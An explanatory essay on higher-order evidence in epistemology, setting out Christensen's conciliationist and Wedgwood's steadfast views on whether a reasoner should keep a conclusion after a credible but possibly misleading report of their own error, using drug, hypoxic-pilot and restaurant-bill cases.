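# When to keep a conclusion after being told the reasoning behind it was flawed

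## The question and the kinds of error report

When someone reaches a conclusion and is then told that the reasoning behind it was probably faulty, they have to decide how much confidence to keep in it. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about this since the mid-2000s. They disagree most sharply about people who reasoned well and then received false but believable news that they hadn't. An error report is a message that an agent's reasoning was, or probably was, flawed, and the evaluator is the person, instrument or system that issues it. An error report is misleading if it is false, even if the agent has good reason to trust the evaluator.

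### Three cases

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a volunteer in an experiment on a drug that impairs logical reasoning. About 80% of people are susceptible. They understand logic puzzles but almost always answer them wrongly, and they feel normal. The other 20% are immune. The volunteer watches videos of earlier subjects confidently defending absurd answers, agrees to take part, and sips a coffee while reading the consent form. Before handing over any pills, the experimenters ask a practice question. All bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. Which of these must be true: that Ferdinand is fierce, that he is not fierce, that he is a bull, or that he is not a bull?

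The two statements are that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. If Ferdinand were a bull, he would be a fierce one, so he is not a bull. He could still be fierce or gentle, because a dog of either temper would fit both statements. The volunteer works this out and becomes extremely confident that only the last option must be true. The experimenters then tell the volunteer that the coffee contained the drug.

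Suppose the volunteer is one of the immune, and reached the right answer by seeing exactly why it is right. The news about the coffee doesn't change that. It also gives no reason to doubt the two statements about bulls, and those statements entail the answer, meaning that if they are true, the answer must be true. Adding facts to a set of premises never cancels an entailment. So in one clear sense, the volunteer's evidence supports the answer as strongly after the news as before it.

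On the other hand, only about one drugged person in five gets such a puzzle right (assuming that the immune do), and the volunteer has no independent evidence of being in that fifth. The volunteer could argue that they are probably immune, because Ferdinand is not a bull, that is the answer they gave, and susceptible people nearly always get these puzzles wrong. The premises and the conclusion are all true. But as Christensen points out, we can imagine susceptible subjects in the videos arguing the same way, insisting that they must be immune because they can simply see that their answers are correct. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether the volunteer may use an argument that works this time but would mislead most of the people who tried it.

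In the second case, from Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008), a pilot does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that her plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement. *Hypoxia*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, describes how the condition can set in without the pilot knowing. Elga supposes that, luckily, the altitude has not affected this pilot and her calculation is flawless. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the pilot knows that her gauges and maps support one of the two answers, enough fuel or not enough, to degree 0.99. She also knows that pilots doing such calculations at this altitude get them right only 50% of the time.

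The restaurant case, which is older and more ordinary, comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split it evenly. Two of them, old friends, work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, which imply totals of $215 and $225, so neither answer is obviously wrong. The two have done this many times and usually agree. When they have disagreed, each has been right as often as the other. Neither is especially tired or has had noticeably more wine than the other, and each feels about as sure as usual. At least one of them has made a mistake, but nothing so far shows which.

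### Terms, and where the debate came from

The pilot's gauges, the restaurant bill and the two statements about bulls are first-order evidence, meaning they bear directly on the question the agent is trying to answer. The altitude and the drugged coffee are higher-order evidence, meaning they bear on whether the agent reasoned well from the first-order evidence. An engine doesn't burn more fuel because the pilot is short of oxygen, so her altitude bears on the fuel question only through its possible effect on her thinking. Christensen notes the odd consequence that the news about the coffee matters a great deal to the person who drank it but gives no reason to change anything to a friend who solved the same puzzle without any coffee.

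The friend's answer of $45 is partly ordinary testimony about the bill and partly a sign that the person who got $43 has made a mistake. Philosophers also use the term "higher-order evidence" more widely. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting also counts evidence about what evidence one has, and about whether that evidence requires a belief or merely permits it. Error reports mostly concern how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, or how well the agent can judge that.

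A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. The pilot might start with a credence of 0.99 that she has enough fuel and, on one view, drop to 0.5 after looking at the altimeter. Defeat is the loss of justification for a belief because of something the believer learns later. In a standard example, a wall looks red, which justifies believing that it is red until one learns that a red lamp is shining on it. News of the drug may not work like news of the lamp. The lamp explains how the wall could look red without being red, but nothing about the coffee suggests how Ferdinand might turn out to be a bull.

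Conciliationism is the view that credible disagreement, or credible evidence of one's own error, rationally requires a change in confidence even from someone who reasoned well. The steadfast view is that someone who reasoned well may remain just as confident in the conclusion. Christensen defends conciliationism, while Ralph Wedgwood defends the steadfast view, holding that competent inference is rational whatever the agent hears about it.

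Both labels grew out of an argument about disagreement. Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic, thought that undecidable disputes should lead us to suspend judgement. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, wrote that if he had no more reason to suspect error in another mind than in his own, a conflict between them reduced him to "a state of neutrality". Kelly (2006) quotes both in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* and argues against them. He uses Gutting's term "epistemic peer" for someone who knows the evidence and arguments equally well and is equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. He argues that once a person has scrutinised the evidence thoroughly, the mere fact that a peer disagrees does not make it irrational to keep the same belief. According to Lougheed (2019), Richard Feldman argued in 2006 that one ought to suspend judgement on any belief that a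 peer disputes. Christensen's restaurant paper came out a year later. Disagreement is a rather messy test, though, because a peer's opinion is evidence about the subject as well as about the reasoner. Cases involving drugs or thin air provide a cleaner test, and philosophers now treat higher-order evidence as a topic in its own right.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When someone says that the volunteer "should" stick with the answer about Ferdinand, they may be answering any of these:

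1. Is the conclusion true?
2. Was the reasoning sound, in the sense that the evidence supported the conclusion and the agent drew it for that reason?
3. Is it rational to keep the conclusion after receiving the error report?
4. Is "keep your conclusion" good advice for an agent who sometimes makes mistakes and can't always tell when?

Truth and sound reasoning come apart in both directions. A susceptible volunteer could pick "not a bull" through sheer muddle, and a forecaster could weigh the data perfectly, expect rain, and get sunshine. ("Sound" is the everyday word here. Logicians reserve it for valid arguments with true premises, and in their sense no sound argument has a false conclusion.)

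Conciliationists and steadfasters disagree mainly about whether sound reasoning is enough to make it rational to keep the conclusion. So it begs the question to argue that the volunteer must be rational to stay confident because they reasoned well, or must be irrational to do so because they received worrying news.

Rationality and good advice are harder to keep apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a helpful distinction, from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but habitually runs late may do best by planning to leave at 10. Similarly, "trust your fuel calculation if you did it properly" would be an excellent plan for pilots who could carry it out, but terrible advice to print in a flight manual, because hypoxic pilots would also believe they were following it.

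One of Christensen's medical cases falls on this boundary. A hospital doctor has just diagnosed a patient and prescribed treatment when a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor becomes less confident, pending a careful recheck. In a variant of the drug case, the doctor has worked out a dose for a critically ill patient, and Christensen asks whether it would be morally acceptable to write the prescription without someone else corroborating it. He thinks that any obligation to corroborate arises because the news should lower the doctor's confidence. That inference from how the doctor should act to what the doctor should believe needs defending. Even a 2% chance of a fatal dose might be reason enough to ask a colleague, since asking takes little effort. So someone could agree that the doctor must ask and still hold that the doctor's high confidence in a correct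 answer was rational throughout.

### What the agent can check

Error reports differ a good deal in how much they give the agent to inspect, and many easy answers to "should I listen?" apply to only one kind of report.

An evaluator may point to a particular faulty step. If the friend at the restaurant says "you forgot to carry the one when you added the tip", the other can check that column. It hardly matters who is speaking, because a child's correct objection is as good as an accountant's. Checking will usually expose a mistaken objection too. If an experimenter says "You went from 'not a fierce bull' to 'not fierce'" to a volunteer who never took that step, the volunteer can find this out by going through the argument again. But the agent has to check the step with the same mind that did the reasoning, so a susceptible volunteer might look at a real error and find nothing wrong.

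Other messages bring new facts about the subject. Christensen imagines a juror who has excellent evidence that a man called Jocko is a murderer, including video footage in which he appears to brag about it. Then the juror learns that Jocko had changed his appearance before the murder and has an identical twin who shares everything that seemed to tie Jocko to the crime. The juror must become less confident, but has no new reason to think they reasoned badly before. They can check whether the twin exists and then reason from the larger body of evidence, trusting their own judgement as much as they did before. In a second version, there is no twin, but the juror learns that someone has slipped them a drug that distorts judgements about which explanation is best. This gives the juror reason to doubt their assessment of the evidence, but doesn't change the evidence in the case file. Strictly,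 news of the twin need not be an error report, though people often deliver such news as one ("you're wrong, he's got a twin").

A rival answer, like the friend's $45, gives the agent two answers to compare. The obvious response is to redo the sum, preferably on paper or by a different route, and to test both answers against something that neither calculation used. Sometimes such a test settles the matter at once. In one of Christensen's variants, the friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks one may largely discount this answer, and not simply because one feels surer. He explains that comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has evidently not done it. No such quick test is available for $43 and $45.

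Other reports concern the reasoner's condition or track record, as do the altimeter reading, the nurse's remark and the news about the coffee. The agent can check the basis for such a report, including whether the altimeter works, how the researchers arrived at the figure of 80%, and how its own past answers fared when somebody checked them. But it cannot tell by introspection whether its reasoning is impaired this time, since impaired reasoning feels just like healthy reasoning. The report also doesn't offer a better answer. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, calls such evidence "object-independent". For example, the altitude would have counted just as much against the pilot's conclusion if she had decided that she didn't have enough fuel.

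The last kind is the bare challenge, which gives no argument or new fact and doesn't say where the error is. It may be a question ("Are you sure?") or a flat verdict. In an example from Whiting, the clues suggest to a detective that the butler is innocent, and an assistant says that it would be irrational to believe this. The remark need not favour the butler's guilt, because the assistant might also say that believing him guilty would be irrational. With only the remark to go on, the detective can consider how much the assistant knows and how often the assistant says this sort of thing to people who have reasoned well. The detective can also ask why, and a good reply would turn the bare challenge into a report about a particular step, which the detective could then check.

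Real messages often mix these kinds of error report. A teacher who writes "sign error in line 3, and you always do this" both points to a step and cites a track record.

### The hard case

Most combinations are not very puzzling, at least in principle. An agent can ignore an evaluator it knows to be worthless. If the evaluator has named a step, the agent can usually check it. If the reasoning really was bad, the steadfast view does not justify keeping the conclusion, because it covers only people who in fact reasoned well. The hard case is a report that comes from a trustworthy source, locates no error, and is false.

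The draft paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* adapts Elga's pilot example. A cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she could carry on to Los Angeles without refuelling. Her credence that she has enough fuel starts at 0.5. She takes in further information, perhaps from her dials and gauges, reasons well, and becomes confident that she can make it. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia for the past several minutes, and that pilots in this state do no better than chance at evaluating such evidence. They are wrong about the hypoxia, but she has every reason to trust them.

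Some philosophers think her credence should go back to about 0.5, and others think she may stay as confident as she was. The draft cites about six for each view. Going back to 0.5 means giving up a conclusion that her evidence about the fuel supports, because of a claim that isn't true. But if she stays confident, she does what a pilot with real hypoxia might well do after the same call, feeling just as clear-headed. Ignoring the report when it is false would be a good rule if she could tell when it was false. But until she can descend, or get someone on the ground to redo the calculation, her main way of telling is to go through the fuel figures again herself, using the judgement that ground control has just given her reason to doubt.

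## Keeping the conclusion because the inference was sound: Wedgwood's view

Wedgwood (2012), in *Justified inference*, holds that if the volunteer who drank the coffee really saw why Ferdinand can't be a bull, the volunteer can rationally keep drawing that conclusion, whatever the experimenters say about the drug. He discusses the drug case late in the paper, while defending a general theory of inference against objections. His verdict and its limits follow largely from definitions he gives earlier.

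### What makes an inference competent

Wedgwood is an internalist about rationality. He thinks it depends only on what is going on in the thinker's mind now or was a moment ago. If two people have the same experiences, beliefs and trains of thought, they are equally rational, even if one of them is looking at a tree and the other is hallucinating one. Where a belief came from years ago doesn't matter either, so someone can rationally believe that Hume was born in 1711 long after forgetting who told them.

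He also treats belief as a matter of degree, and he allows for conditional belief, which is confidence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. Wedgwood says that someone accepts an argument when they are confident in its conclusion on the supposition of its premises. In his view, an inference is the mental event of coming to accept an argument, or of reaffirming it. So a person who infers that Ferdinand is not a bull becomes confident of this on the supposition that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, but they needn't believe that all bulls are fierce.

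Wedgwood calls an argument "rationally accessible" if a person can use it in rational inference. Rationally accessible deductive arguments include instances of certain basic rules, such as modus ponens (from "if p then q" and "p" to "q"), and steps that hold because of what words mean, such as the step from "x is an uncle" to "x is male". The only coherent way to accept such an argument is to have the highest possible confidence in the conclusion, given the premises. Wedgwood also counts as rationally accessible any argument that the thinker rationally believes will not lead from truth to falsehood.

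Some non-deductive arguments are rationally accessible too. People can normally take their experience at face value, expect the sun to rise in the east because it always has, and perhaps infer the best explanation of what they observe. These arguments call for high confidence in the conclusion, though not necessarily the highest, and other beliefs can defeat them. According to Wedgwood, an argument is defeated when a thinker's other beliefs commit them to little confidence in the conclusion given the premises. For example, someone who knows that a red lamp is shining on a wall should have little confidence that the wall is red given that it looks red.

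A competent inference manifests a disposition that can lead the thinker to accept only rationally accessible arguments. Wedgwood leaves it to psychologists to find out which dispositions people have. One person may respond to modus ponens as such, while another responds to some instances of it along with other good arguments. But a disposition that also led the thinker to accept fallacies would not qualify, and neither would a lucky guess. A susceptible volunteer who reached "not a bull" through muddled thinking alone has not made a competent inference.

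Wedgwood then makes three proposals:

1. A person's whole set of lasting beliefs is rational only if it is coherent, and not by accident.
2. Competent inferences are always rational, without exception.
3. If someone rationally draws an inference from premises they rationally believe, it is always rational for them to manifest a disposition to add the conclusion to their beliefs, leaving everything else as it was except where coherence requires a change.

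The first proposal concerns lasting states of mind, and Wedgwood suggests that non-accidental coherence is also enough to make them rational. A lasting belief is rational because it fits with everything else the person believes. The other two proposals concern events, and an event of inferring is rational because of the process that produced it.

This distinction matters for error reports because the volunteer has already drawn the inference when the report arrives. Proposal 2 covers that inference and any later occasion when the volunteer competently goes through the argument again. It doesn't cover the opinion that the volunteer keeps afterwards without repeating the argument. Wedgwood relies on coherence for that case. He says that someone is rational if they accept a valid argument precisely because it coheres with all their other beliefs, even if they have compelling but misleading evidence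 that their beliefs are incoherent.

### The drug case

Wedgwood first argues that news of the drug does not defeat the inference in the way that news of the lamp does, because a coherent thinker must be fully confident in the conclusion of a valid argument given its premises. On his formula, a coherent person's credence in q given p is their credence in "p and q" divided by their credence in p. Let p be the two statements about bulls and q the claim that Ferdinand is not a bull. Since p entails q, "p and q" is true in exactly the same possible situations as p, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is still 1 if we consider only the situations in which the coffee contained the drug.

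He then rejects the idea that an inference is rational only if it is also rational for the thinker to believe that it is, and says that his internalism gives this idea no support. On his view, an inference is rational because of the kind of process it actually was, and the thinker's own opinion of that process makes no difference. Suppose the volunteer is immune and worked the answer out competently. The experimenters' announcement gives the volunteer reason to think that the process was bad, but the inference was still competent, and it will be competent again if the volunteer repeats it.

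Wedgwood allows the volunteer to doubt that they are reasoning competently, since introspection is a fallible guide to which dispositions a person is exercising. The volunteer may even doubt that they are currently following any valid argument. A minute later, they may wonder whether they inferred "not a bull" from the two statements, or something slightly different. But Wedgwood denies that any of these doubts "trickle down" to the inference about Ferdinand.

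Proposal 2 is arguably true almost by definition, because Wedgwood introduces rationally accessible arguments as the ones that people can use in rational inference, and then defines competent inference in terms of them. Someone who disagrees with him about the volunteer could say that the argument stopped being rationally accessible when the experimenters mentioned the coffee. So the substantive claim is that a basic deductive rule remains available to a thinker whatever they learn about their own reliability. Wedgwood suggests that the basic rules include those built into a thinker's grasp of the relevant concepts. That helps him a little, because the volunteer clearly still understands "all" and "not".

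### Why perception and memory are different

Wedgwood concedes that misleading evidence of unreliability can sometimes defeat a belief. If someone has compelling evidence that their senses are not working properly, it may be irrational for them to believe what they seem to see, even if their eyesight is perfect. He says the same about memory. So he needs to explain why reasoning is different.

His explanation is that seeing and hallucinating can involve the same internal process, in which a person has an experience and forms a belief based on it. Evidence that the senses are unreliable is about the connection between the experience and the outside world. Misleading evidence of bad reasoning instead supports a false hypothesis about the internal process itself, so the volunteer comes to suspect that a competent inference was incompetent.

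I don't think this difference should determine whether a warning can defeat a belief, and a made-up case shows why. An optician gives a patient eye drops before a reading test. The optician might warn that the drops make letters look like other letters, or that they leave vision alone but disrupt the step from how a letter looks to which letter the patient takes it to be. Either way, the optician adds that 80% of patients given the drops misread the chart. In fact, the drops have had no effect on this patient. By Wedgwood's criterion, the first warning can defeat the patient's belief that the top letter is an E because it concerns the link with the outside world, but the second can't because it concerns the internal process. Yet both warnings give the patient equal reason to distrust that belief.

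Internalism doesn't settle the matter either. The volunteer's belief that the coffee contained a drug is part of their state of mind, so an internalist can count it as relevant. Wedgwood claims only that an internalist can treat such evidence as idle, present alongside a competent inference without making it a different process. A conciliationist can reply that rationality depends on the thinker's whole state of mind, including what they have just heard.

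Wedgwood has a better defence in his own account of defeat. Suppose someone learns that 80% of the things that look red in a certain room are white things under a red lamp. Their confidence that a wall there is red, given that it looks red, should fall to about 0.2. The argument about Ferdinand can't be defeated this way, because the probability of its conclusion given its premises stays at 1. So the contrast with perception holds for deductive arguments, but mainly because the premises entail the conclusion, not because one kind of evidence concerns the inside of the mind.

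Even so, Wedgwood's view protects less reasoning than one might expect. A pilot doing a long fuel calculation has to read dials and remember subtotals. If ground control warns her that pilots at her altitude misread dials or forget figures, Wedgwood's concession about perception and memory applies, and the warning may defeat her conclusion even if all her arithmetic is competent.

Wedgwood's later books keep the general framework. According to Hasan's review, *The Value of Rationality* (2017) still treats rationality as coherence and as an internal standard, including coherence between beliefs and sensory experiences. *Rationality and Belief* (2023) adopts that conception, and also discusses the defeasibility of inference and whether the beliefs it is rational to have now depend partly on one's past beliefs. Keeping the framework doesn't commit Wedgwood to the 2012 verdict, though, because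 a coherence theorist could still ask whether confidence about Ferdinand coheres with believing that one's logic is probably impaired.

### Rational, but not justified in thinking so

Wedgwood accepts that, on his view, someone may rationally draw an inference even though it would not be rational for them to believe that the inference is rational. He calls this a "weird situation" and compares it to a failure of the JJ thesis, which says that whenever you justifiedly believe something, you have justification for believing that you do. The JJ thesis resembles the KK thesis, which says that whenever you know something, you are in a position to know that you know it. Wedgwood finds Timothy Williamson's criticisms of the KK thesis persuasive, and he thinks that if the KK thesis fails, it shouldn't seem strange that the JJ thesis fails too.

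He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since knowledge is more like a lasting state, while he is discussing the rationality of an event. But he thinks the failure is easier to understand for events. To judge whether a particular inference was rational, a person has to pick it out by introspection or memory, and both are fallible.

Other philosophers reject this view because, in some cases of misleading higher-order evidence, it seems to imply that a person could rationally believe "p, but my evidence doesn't support p". Munroe argues in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence and Rationality* that we can't always rationally believe what we have evidence to believe.

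Another difficulty is that a perfectly coherent volunteer would conclude that the drug probably hadn't affected them. The volunteer is certain that "not a bull" is the right answer and knows that they gave it, perhaps because they said it aloud, so they should be certain that they answered correctly. If immune people always solve the puzzle and susceptible people solve it one time in 20, the volunteer's credence that they are immune should then rise from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83.

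Christensen imagines susceptible people making exactly this argument in the videos, and his Independence principle forbids it because it uses the disputed reasoning to answer the challenge. The argument also narrows the gap between the volunteer's confidence in the answer and their confidence in their own competence. The gap can be wider with other questions. If susceptible people get a yes-or-no question right half the time, a correct answer raises the volunteer's credence that they are immune only to a third, so they can still seriously doubt that they reasoned well.

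### Inductive conclusions and other people's words

The examples so far have mostly been deductive, and Wedgwood's argument is strongest there. He says that if the drug case were a counterexample to his theory, it could be one even when the inference was deductive, and that ordinary defeat can't explain such a case. This doesn't show that news of a drug never defeats a non-deductive inference. A forecaster who expects rain is not fully confident of it even given all the data, so their confidence could fall without any logical incoherence. Whether it should fall depends on whether their other beliefs commit them to having less confidence in rain given those data. Wedgwood can deny that the news about the drug commits them to this, since the news isn't about the weather, but he can't prove that he is right by pointing to an entailment.

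Wedgwood's example is also about a drug, so applying his view to what an evaluator says extends it. The extension is easy when the evaluator only reports on the reasoner's condition. If ground control wrongly tells a pilot that she is short of oxygen, she is in much the same position as the immune volunteer, at least for the deductive parts of her calculation.

Evaluators may also comment on the evidence itself. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl 2023) describes a man called Moe, who knows that an urn contains 100 balls and sees that the first 99 are black. His most trusted colleagues give him strong but misleading evidence that this doesn't make the last ball likely to be black. Moe believes them, yet he becomes more confident that the last ball is black. Kearl thinks Moe deserves some credit, because his evidence does support the conclusion and the claim he disregards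 is false. He compares Moe to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that morality requires him to turn Jim in. But Kearl doesn't claim that Moe is fully rational, since Moe's beliefs are plainly incoherent.

Wedgwood's definition of defeat seems to put Moe in a worse position than the volunteer. If Moe rationally believes that 99 black balls don't make a black one likely, he is committed to less confidence in the conclusion given the premise. If that confidence is low enough, the colleagues have defeated his inference in the ordinary way, and it is no longer competent. So a false report about what the evidence supports may defeat an inductive inference where a false report about a drug would not.

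A rival answer to a deductive problem is a different case. The bill, the tip and the number of diners entail each person's share, so a perfectly coherent diner who was certain of those figures would be certain of the share too. A friend's different answer would change nothing unless it suggested that someone had misread the bill. This result follows from treating coherence as the standard.

### The objection from Neptune

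In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following its expected orbit. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams suspected that an unknown planet was disturbing it. Physics Today's *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* recounts that the new planet was predicted mathematically before anyone observed it.

Campos (2025), in *Competent inference and the (ir)rationality of level-splitting*, uses this history against Wedgwood. She imagines Jim, an astronomer of the 1830s, who infers from the behaviour of Uranus that Newton's theory of gravitation does not fit the observations. Le Verrier and Adams reason more cautiously, allowing that there may be another planet. Campos argues that both inferences are competent by Wedgwood's definition, but that Jim would have been more rational to allow for a planet too, given how successful Newton's theory had been. Jim then learns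 that the planet has been discovered. If competence is enough to make his conclusion rational whatever the circumstances, it seems that he may rationally go on believing that Newton's theory fails while admitting that the evidence shows otherwise. Campos replies that this could be rational only if it were better than the other responses open to him, and she doubts that it is.

Wedgwood can agree that Jim should change his mind. News of Neptune is first-order evidence about the solar system, like the news that Jocko has a twin. If Jim's argument was deductive, it needed a premise that ruled out an unknown planet, and he has learned that this premise is false. He can still accept the argument in Wedgwood's sense, because the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but he should no longer believe the conclusion. If the argument was non-deductive, the discovery defeats it in the ordinary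 way. In either case, Jim's example doesn't test Wedgwood's claim about the drug, because nobody has told Jim anything about the state of his mind.

The objection does show that Proposal 2 is easy to misread. A competent inference doesn't entitle anyone to be confident in its conclusion if they were too confident in the premises. Before the discovery, a perfectly rational Jim would have been unsure whether there was another planet, and so unsure whether Newton's theory was in trouble. His mistake looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Astronomers later proposed another planet to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, and that planet didn't exist.

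### Perfect thinkers and good advice

Campos also objects that none of us is perfectly rational. Wedgwood would not dispute this. He calculates that perfect coherence could require someone with opinions on n propositions to be sensitive to as many as n × 2ⁿ arguments, which is about 21 million for just 20 propositions. He doubts that any of us will ever manage this, but he maintains that perfect rationality only has to be possible and can be very hard to achieve.

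Wedgwood adds that the meaning of "rationally required" depends on which ways of thinking we regard as available to a person. In his idealised sense, a perfectly rational way of thinking is always available. In a more realistic sense, people need only think in the least irrational way they can. Awkwardly, the realistic sense may require different things of different volunteers. The immune one can reason competently about Ferdinand, and has just done so. A susceptible one may be unable to, and doubting their answer may be the least irrational response available to them.

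For this reason, Wedgwood separates rationality from good advice. He says it may be good advice to urge imperfect thinkers to heed evidence that they are reasoning badly, because this could keep them from being egregiously irrational. A simple scoring rule shows how large the benefit can be. Each volunteer's penalty is the square of the gap between their credence in their answer and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the immune 20% are right and everyone else is wrong, the average penalty is about 0.78 when all the volunteers keep a credence of 0.99, and 0.16 when they all drop to 0.2. But the immune do worse by following the advice, since their own penalty rises from 0.0001 to 0.64.

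Wedgwood's critics may feel that he has conceded the most important point, since "Hold firm if your inference was competent" is no better as guidance than the flight-manual advice about fuel calculations. In *Rationality and Higher-order Awareness*, Sturgeon (2022) defends a rival account of one everyday kind of rationality, which relies on people's first-person awareness of their own thinking as it unfolds. He uses that awareness to explain how defeat works. If we judge the volunteer by such a standard, it is much harder to dismiss what they know about the coffee as irrelevant.

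The best reply for Wedgwood is that a standard can be correct even if people can't always tell whether they meet it. The rule "believe what follows from your premises" doesn't help someone who can't see what follows, but that person still makes a mistake if they believe something else. Conciliationists face a version of the same problem, because a volunteer whose logic is impaired may also make mistakes in working out how far to lower their confidence. Still, most of the volunteers could follow the instruction "drop to 0.2", while to follow "stay confident if you reasoned competently" they would have to judge whether they reasoned competently, which the experimenters have given them reason to doubt.

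## Lowering confidence because of the report: Christensen's view

Christensen, by contrast, thinks the immune volunteer should become much less confident when the experimenters mention the coffee, even after seeing exactly why Ferdinand can't be a bull. He suggests that readers who doubt this ask whether the volunteer could reasonably bet heavily on the answer. Suppose a bet wins $1 if the answer is right and loses $50 if it is wrong. At a credence of 0.99, the bet is worth 49 cents on average, so a volunteer who rationally stays that confident ought to accept it. Most people would probably advise the volunteer to decline. Wedgwood could reply that this advice is good only for people who can't tell whether they are immune, so the bet doesn't settle the matter.

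### Why a report about the thinker is evidence

It can seem odd to treat the news about the coffee as evidence about Ferdinand. Kelly noticed a similar oddity in treating other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose Alice and Ben have the same evidence, and Alice reaches a conclusion first and tells Ben. If her belief gives Ben extra support for the conclusion, it seems that it should give her extra support too. But it would be silly for Alice to grow more confident because she notices she is already confident. Christensen answers that Alice's belief is a check on Ben's thinking, but she can't use it to check itself. If Ben was leaning the other way, her belief gives him reason to suspect that he has misread the evidence.

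For the same reason, the coffee matters only to the person who drank it. We could say that the drinker and a sober friend don't have exactly the same evidence, since only the drinker can add "and I am the person who drank it". Christensen doesn't object to this, but he points out that we would include that fact in the evidence only because it matters here who the thinker is.

A more serious challenge comes from the philosopher Hartry Field, who once defined evidence in terms of how credible a claim is when we ignore the thinker's computational limits. By that standard, a logical truth is always fully credible, and a famous logician's disbelief is no evidence against it. So Christensen imagines a cognitively perfect agent, who grasps every logical relation and sees exactly how strongly any data support any hypothesis. She could still receive powerful evidence that she had taken a drug that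 makes false claims seem clearly true. The evidence would be misleading, but perfect agents generally heed misleading evidence, and Christensen sees no reason why being perfect should entitle her to ignore this evidence.

The argument depends on the difference between being perfect and having reason to think so. Skipper's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* gives the example of Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician who writes down a flawless proof and then learns that she had probably been under the influence of a logic-impairing drug. To stay confident, she would have to assume, without independent reason, that the news is misleading. This holds even if she is in fact infallible, because how reliable her mind is today is an empirical question, and she can't be certain of the answer just by thinking about it.

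In 2010, Christensen described news that one's reasoning was flawed as evidence that one's earlier belief was less than rational. He now thinks that reliability matters more, as he told Marshall in the interview *Disagreement*. He imagines two weather forecasters with the same data, only one of whom expects rain. An oracle who knows all about epistemology, but nothing about the weather, assures them that both forecasts are perfectly rational. If the two have equally good records in past disagreements, Christensen thinks each should still become less confident. Being told that your reasoning was faulty is worrying mainly because faulty reasoning tends to give wrong answers.

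### How this differs from ordinary defeat

John Pollock used the term "undercutting defeater" for evidence that undermines the connection between someone's evidence and their conclusion, such as news that a red lamp is shining on an object that looks red. News that a drug has impaired someone's reasoning seems similar, but Richard Feldman suggested that the two differ in how much of the connection remains. Things that look red usually are red, and the lamp is an exception, while someone who learns that they reasoned badly has reason to doubt that there was ever any connection.

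Christensen thinks this isn't quite right. Suppose a witness saw a yellow Hummer near a murder, which points to Jocko because he drives one. Then we learn that Jocko's Hummer was repossessed a month earlier and he now drives a beige Hyundai. This is ordinary undercutting, yet it entirely removes the connection between yellow Hummers and Jocko's guilt.

He locates the difference in what the agent can do with the evidence afterwards, and his clearest illustration is a scientist waiting for a result. On Sunday, she knows that if her instrument gives a certain reading on Monday, her hypothesis is very likely true. She also considers two things that might happen at Monday's breakfast:

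- An electrical surge might throw the instrument out of calibration. Supposing on Sunday that she will get the reading and that there will be a surge, she isn't confident of the hypothesis. If she learns both things on Monday, she shouldn't be confident then either.
- Someone might slip her a drug that distorts judgements about what explains what. Supposing on Sunday that she will get the reading and that someone will drug her, she is still confident of the hypothesis, since her coffee can't affect the experiment. But if she learns both things on Monday, Christensen thinks she should not be confident.

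In the drug case, she therefore ends up with less confidence than she thought on Sunday those facts would warrant. She might try to avoid this by remembering what she concluded on Sunday, but Christensen can add that the drug is also known to distort memories of past opinions. He doesn't claim that the case refutes the standard rule for updating probabilities, because she has also learned that it is now Monday, and he accepts that this may count as further evidence.

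Christensen explains the difference by saying that she must "bracket" some of her reasons, or set them aside at least in part. After the surge, she can weigh everything she knows in her usual way, and her evidence as a whole no longer favours the hypothesis. After the drug, her evidence still favours it, but she can't rely on her own judgement that it does. He describes such a person as "barred from giving a certain part of my evidence its due".

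### Independence

Without some rule about what reasoning to set aside, anyone could dismiss any warning about their reasoning. A pilot who sees from her altimeter that she may be too short of oxygen to think clearly could argue that her gauges show enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that her thinking is therefore fine. In Christensen's view, she would be begging the question even if the gauges do show enough fuel.

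The flaw in the argument is surprisingly hard to identify. The argument isn't circular in the textbook sense, because its only premises are the readings and the fact that she reached a certain conclusion, and neither depends on her thinking being fine. Philosophers also object to using a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable, but she isn't doing that, since arithmetic is reliable at any altitude. Christensen concludes that we need a further principle.

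An early version of Christensen's principle, proposed for disagreements, requires people to assess a friend's opinion independently of their own reasoning on the disputed matter. *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen 2018) extends the principle to every kind of higher-order evidence. On this view, the rational response to evidence that bears on someone's thinking about a question depends on an assessment of how reliable that thinking is, and the assessment must be "independent of that thinking".

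The pilot can't avoid this problem by redoing the calculation if the warning is about her condition, because a fresh calculation is as doubtful as the first. Han van Wietmarschen has argued that a disagreement casts doubt only on the reasoning someone has already done, so only that reasoning needs setting aside. Christensen replies with the example of a pilot who looks at her altimeter before she reads the fuel gauges. She hasn't reasoned about the fuel yet, but she already has grounds to distrust any reasoning she is about to do. The example also matters for Wedgwood's view, since he counts each competent repetition of an inference as rational.

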